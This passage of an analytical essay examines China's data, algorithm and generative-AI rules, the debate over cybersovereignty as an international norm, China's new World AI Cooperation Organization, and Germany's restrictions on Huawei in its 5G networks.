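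Companies began to register their algorithms in 2022. A BBC report carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China tech giants including Alibaba ByteDance and Tencent share algorithm data* describes some of the public entries. According to Douyin's entry, its algorithm gauges users' interests from what they click, comment on, like or dislike. This reveals little that users could not have guessed, though companies may have told the CAC more than it published.

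Generative AI came under similar rules in August 2023. The April draft would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data and keep generated content true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could have promised to do. Under the final measures, companies must take effective steps to improve accuracy, and the rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. Companies must still uphold "core socialist values", and services that can influence public opinion must still pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

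The "synthesized" label of 2019 has also grown into a detailed system. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that could mislead people, and to add a hidden label to the file's metadata. Platforms such as Toutiao must check uploads for the hidden label and warn readers if they find it or other signs of AI. Users may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The label therefore informs readers and helps the authorities trace who made something.

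In January 2026 an amended Cybersecurity Law became the first of the three national laws to include an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, setting ethical rules and monitoring risks. It sets no detailed duties for AI companies; those are still in the CAC's measures.

### What the rules are for

Many American observers see these rules mainly as instruments of state control. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Evolving Data Governance Regime* (2022) acknowledges that some of the protections resemble those of other countries but judges them generally more restrictive. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Strengthens Data Security with New Regulations* argues that the 2025 regulations aim to establish routine audits of all data stored in China. Cory (2026), in testimony to the same commission, lists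 the convergence of personal data and national security as a trend to watch.

Creemers offers better evidence for this view than the audits do, because many governments inspect companies. The algorithm rules cover commercial services and were never meant to apply to government bodies. Creemers sees the same pattern in the Personal Information Protection Law, which gives people rights as consumers and employees but not strong, enforceable rights against the state. A government concerned only with privacy would have had no reason to leave those out.

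But people in China did want protection from companies. DigiChina's *What China's 2018 Internet Governance Tells Us About What's Next*, by Mingli Shi, connects the early privacy rules to growing public awareness of how companies misused data. In DigiChina's discussion of algorithms, Paul Triolo described platforms that charged more to returning customers or to people with expensive phones, and saw the algorithm rules partly as a response to complaints about such practices. The social theorist Timo Daum also takes the consumer protections seriously. Daum compares them to the European model, while noting that the leadership combines them with measures to make digital companies serve the Party's long-term goals.

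Others emphasise economic strategy. In *China's Tech Turnaround*, for The Wire China, Graham Webster treats the crackdown on technology companies and the later investment in AI as part of a long pattern of shifts in Beijing's approach to technology. The Data Security Law fits this explanation well, as its 2020 draft had a chapter on development that included a plan for a data market. However, the explanation is hard to disprove because it accounts for both crackdowns and subsidies.

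One way to compare these explanations is to look at what officials gave up between draft and final text. In late 2021 the CAC proposed that apps obtain explicit consent before using personal data for recommendations. The Taipei Times (2021) pointed out that this could have eroded the business models of Douyin and the shopping site Taobao. The final regulations, in force since 2025, require only that users be able to turn recommendations off. Officials likewise relaxed the export thresholds and the accuracy rule for generative AI when strict versions would have been costly for business, but they did not relax the duties to promote approved values or to register services that could sway public opinion.

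This suggests that the government is least willing to give up control over public opinion, and that economic growth limits how far it will go in protecting consumers. But these are only a handful of cases, and they don't show that one plan lay behind them all. The Carnegie Endowment found that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and the platforms' own policy researchers all helped shape the algorithm rules.

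Tai seems to have published no assessment of the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the 2024 export rules, the amended Cybersecurity Law, or the measures on algorithms, generative AI and labelling. The closest thing to a judgement is a passage in the June 2019 digest about a Chinese guide to the GDPR, Europe's privacy law. The guide recommended that China negotiate a data-transfer agreement with the European Union. Tai and Webster wrote that such an agreement might require concessions on state power and individual rights that Beijing was "unwilling or unable to make".

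Tai has been more outspoken about how outsiders read such rules. In *Painting Tech Dystopia* (2022), the transcript of a December 2021 talk, Tai criticises Western journalists who took vague documents about "social credit" and imagined a country where everyone has a three-digit score. Tai argued that government documents anywhere show only a small part of what is happening, and that even a translated text needs its political context. Tai advised looking for research done on the ground and checking what Chinese users say online. In autumn 2021, the authorities tried to use phone locations to find people who might have met someone with Covid. The system gave so many people a red health code that users of Weibo, the social media site, wrote songs and poems mocking it.

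## What the argument implies for international governance and for Europe

### China as a maker of rules

People who study China's diplomacy also disagree about how much to read into its official documents. Many think Beijing is a norm entrepreneur, an actor that tries to persuade others to accept a new general rule of behaviour. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) argues that China wants the values, institutions and standards that govern AI worldwide to mirror the Communist Party's rules at home, much as the United States once shaped the internet's institutions to suit democratic values and Western companies. Until recently, China relied mainly on exporting equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems. Now it also tries to change what governments say and agree at the United Nations. On this view, the exports give China material power, and the diplomacy makes its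 state-centred approach look legitimate. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) describe the same diplomacy as a threat to the United States.

Some observers go further and think China wants to rebuild the institutions. China has a plausible motive, because it spent about 15 years negotiating to join the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, and had to accept economic reforms demanded by existing members, above all the United States. The rules for the internet were still unsettled when China became powerful, so, as Tai and Zhu acknowledge, it had a chance to make rules there instead of accepting them.

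The usual evidence for this view is the failed attempt to strengthen the ITU at a 2012 conference in Dubai, where China joined Russia and several Arab states in seeking more government control over how the internet is run. Tai and Zhu think people read too much into this. If China had a plan for reform, it would have tried again, but by the time they wrote it had made no other major attempt. They also doubt that such a plan would make sense, because China has done well under the existing arrangements and changing them would mean overcoming a great deal of inertia. In other international bodies, China has mostly supported the status quo and pressed for reform only where its core interests were at stake.

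This is persuasive about ICANN, whose structure has stayed the same, but less so about China's ambitions in general. A government that loses once may wait for a better opportunity, and a field that still has few institutions would offer one.

### Why Tai and Zhu doubt that cybersovereignty is a norm

The campaign for cybersovereignty went badly. At the first World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in 2014, the organisers slipped a draft declaration under participants' doors in the middle of the night before the closing ceremony. Among other things, it affirmed the need to "respect Internet sovereignty of all countries". Anyone planning a serious campaign would have known that foreign guests don't like to endorse a text they have had no time to consider. Tai and Zhu compare the episode to the way slogans spread inside China before they have a settled meaning. They concede that a sincere campaign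 can still fail, so Wuzhen is better evidence of poor planning than of what China wanted.

The lack of concrete proposals is a stronger objection. A rule of behaviour has to tell states what to do, and scholars have drawn different rules from China's statements. Tai and Zhu quote Nigel Inkster, who takes cybersovereignty to mean that the need to protect sovereignty and security should limit the free flow of information. Jon Lindsay took it to mean that states should not exert any uninvited influence in another state's information space. If the British government paid for a Chinese-language news site, China could block it under Inkster's reading, but under Lindsay's, Britain would already have broken the rule by paying for it.

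Many of the aims that Chinese writers attached to cybersovereignty also belonged to other policies. Independence from foreign technology became part of the industrial plan Made in China 2025, and officials came to treat the protection of critical infrastructure as a matter of national security. Tai and Zhu wonder whether cybersovereignty has any distinct meaning beyond the most basic sense of sovereignty, the right to be left alone.

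These objections assume that a norm needs clear content, which is debatable. Governments endorsed "sustainable development" without agreeing on what it required, and the vagueness probably helped. A government that wants an excuse to block websites doesn't need a precise doctrine from Beijing either. Tai and Zhu knew of no research on whether cybersovereignty has changed any state's behaviour. Basu, who takes China's ambitions seriously, reports that internet shutdowns and content blocking have spread to democracies such as India and Indonesia as well as to Iran and Russia. But Basu attributes this mainly to domestic politics in those countries, which supports Tai and Zhu's doubts.

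### From sovereignty to data

Tai and Zhu suggested that China's turn to data governance might be a much better example of norm entrepreneurship than cybersovereignty. They had in mind the Global Data Security Initiative, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced in September 2020. It called on governments not to make their companies bring home data collected abroad or take data held in another country without that country's permission, and on technology companies not to build back doors into their products. At least in principle, one can tell whether a government or company has broken rules like these.

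Tai and Zhu point out that the diplomatic shift came while China was developing detailed data regulations at home. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. This is the domestic counterpart of the initiative's rule on data held abroad. But the same law claims authority over people outside China whose handling of data harms China's national security or its citizens' rights. American and European laws also apply abroad, but China's claim is hard to reconcile with a right to non-interference.

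The initiative also served China's immediate interests. The United States was pressing its allies to keep Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, out of their 5G networks, partly for fear of back doors. The initiative let China respond to that fear and object to the American CLOUD Act in one document. A norm entrepreneur can be self-interested, as the United States was when it promoted the free flow of information.

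But Chinese officials still use the older term. In July 2026 they presented a position paper on cyber governance to a UN body on information technology security. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 says the paper again promotes respect for cyber sovereignty. He was one of the experts who commented in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia.

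### What China has proposed for AI

Tai and Zhu's article does not discuss AI, and Tai seems to have published no signed statement on how the world should govern it. But one can ask about China's AI proposals, as Tai and Zhu ask about cybersovereignty, whether they contain rules, institutions and commitments or are another flexible slogan.

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, looks much like a slogan. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, highlights two of the initiative's principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026): that states should respect national sovereignty in the use of AI, and that AI should be a global public good under the UN framework. Neither principle specifies what a government may or may not do.

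In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that connected AI, sustainable development and national sovereignty. This was a much better result for China than Wuzhen, although governments readily agree to non-binding resolutions. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a more detailed Global AI Governance Action Plan, with thirteen points on subjects such as safety, computing infrastructure and data standards. Li also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), but Basu found that the proposal gave few details of how it would work.

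A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

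By early August, eight more countries had joined. SESEC's list of the 37 members includes democracies as well as autocracies, with Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Senegal alongside Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar. Neither India nor any member of the European Union is on the list. By a Chinese estimate, the members account for nearly half of the world's population, though China's 1.4 billion people make up a large part of that.

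WAICO is an institution, with a Council that takes decisions, a Secretariat that carries them out and a permanent headquarters in Shanghai. The Council can set up working groups and admit observers. This structure goes well beyond anything Tai and Zhu found attached to cybersovereignty, even though WAICO was still settling its leadership in August.

China has also made some commitments that outsiders will be able to check, mostly to provide training. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes plans for about 5,000 training places through cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, adds that China will deploy an AI weather warning system.

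WAICO mostly lacks rules. According to SESEC, its priorities are to build up members' AI capabilities, to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's work. None of these would require a member to test a model, ban a use or accept an inspection. The conference in Shanghai also produced an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), but action plans do not usually bind anyone.

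To Blablová, WAICO therefore looks mostly like a "container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and she thinks it may be a mistake to see it mainly as a body that sets norms. Her point resembles Tai and Zhu's complaint that the aims of cybersovereignty belonged to other policies.

Caster thinks institutions can spread norms without writing them down, by training officials, bringing governments together and coordinating research. This can gradually change what participants regard as good practice, and they can then argue for it in more influential bodies. China wouldn't need to replace those bodies. Within the UN system, it already prefers bodies where governments decide to forums where companies and civil society groups also take part, such as the Internet Governance Forum. Even so, Caster calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful"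 for now.

Tai and Zhu can't rule this out, because they looked for a norm in what Chinese authors wrote, not in practice. Blablová also thinks norms might spread more through technology than through documents. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and adapt the models. Chatham House cites nearly one billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. A Kenyan company that uses Qwen because it is cheap is not endorsing a view of sovereignty, although Basu warns that Chinese models may censor some political content wherever people use them. China may also restrict foreign downloads. Chatham House says officials have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to allow them.

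Joining WAICO is weak evidence that a country agrees with China. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing, and two months later many of them signed on to WAICO. But WAICO offers them training and technology and seems to ask for little in return, so they could join without sharing China's views on censorship or AI regulation. Basu may still be right that most will not adopt those views wholesale.

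Tai and Zhu describe the rise of cybersovereignty as a reaction to outside pressure, above all Hillary Clinton's campaign for internet freedom. WAICO is harder to reconcile with this part of the article. In 2018 the first Trump administration still promoted internet freedom and accused China of hiding behind "notions of sovereignty". At the start of 2026 the second Trump administration withdrew from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. China's diplomacy became more ambitious as this pressure eased. China may now be reacting to something else, such as American dominance in AI, but its diplomacy no longer looks like a response to criticism of censorship.

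### German digital sovereignty and Huawei

Tai does not appear to have said what Germany's policy towards China should be. The announcement for Tai's 2022 session with Nathan Law at re:publica included a call to "fight to protect our democracies", but that is a conference's description of an event, not a policy. The 2022 article briefly compares German and Chinese ideas about sovereignty.

Tai and Zhu place states on a continuum according to how much state intervention online they defend, with China towards the extreme end, rather than dividing them into supporters and opponents of online sovereignty. They add that states disagree about which kinds of intervention are legitimate. Experts warned the German parliament in 2021 about a loss of "digital sovereignty", but they were unlikely to support a right to censor as extensively as China does. Germany does share China's concern about the security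 of hardware in critical infrastructure.

The difference in kind between Chinese and European content restrictions matters more than where each falls on the continuum of state intervention. European authorities also restrict content, and Germany, for example, bans Nazi symbols. But a German publisher can challenge a ban in an independent court, and the ban on Nazi symbols doesn't protect the governing party from criticism.

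Germany and China are closer on hardware. In April 2021 the German parliament passed the IT Security Act 2.0, which required operators of critical infrastructure to notify the interior ministry before first using certain critical components. The manufacturer had to declare that it was trustworthy. The ministry could forbid a component that was likely to endanger public order or security, and could consider whether a foreign government controlled the manufacturer. The law did not name Huawei, but German newspapers understood that it was aimed at the company. The reasoning is similar to that of Chinese officials who worry about American chips.

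Germany became stricter slowly. In July 2024 the ministry and the country's mobile operators agreed that the operators would remove critical components made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. The operators have until the end of 2029 to replace the two companies' management systems in the rest of the network. In November 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Germany would not allow Huawei components in its future 6G networks.

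This history shows that a clearer rule doesn't help much if other governments doubt that China would let its companies keep it. The 2020 data initiative made a concrete call for companies not to build back doors, which addressed the fear behind the German law. But Chinese companies must cooperate when the police or security services demand data for national security, so German officials would have to trust the Chinese state as well as Huawei.

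"Digital sovereignty" also has the same form as the Chinese compounds, and it makes the choice of a supplier sound like a question of national independence. Tai and Zhu wrote that Western speakers seldom make this kind of link, which is less true now. They can still say that China was the first major power to put sovereignty at the centre of its internet diplomacy, and their historical account may explain why China did so first.

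Europeans also have to decide what to do about WAICO. Caster wants them to treat it as a competitor to the EU's rights-based approach to AI, and to watch which states follow Serbia, a founding member, in joining. Georgia already has, and both countries are candidates for EU membership. In *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation*, Abram, Sandvall and colleagues present a case for working with Beijing. Blablová gives one possible reason to do so. Studies have found that users can get round the safety limits of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of comparable Western ones, so WAICO could do some good if it led to stricter testing.

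Tai and Zhu make no recommendation, but their argument suggests judging each Chinese proposal by what it would require states to do, whether or not it mentions sovereignty. A European government could then support common safety tests and still reject a text that treats censorship as a sovereign right.
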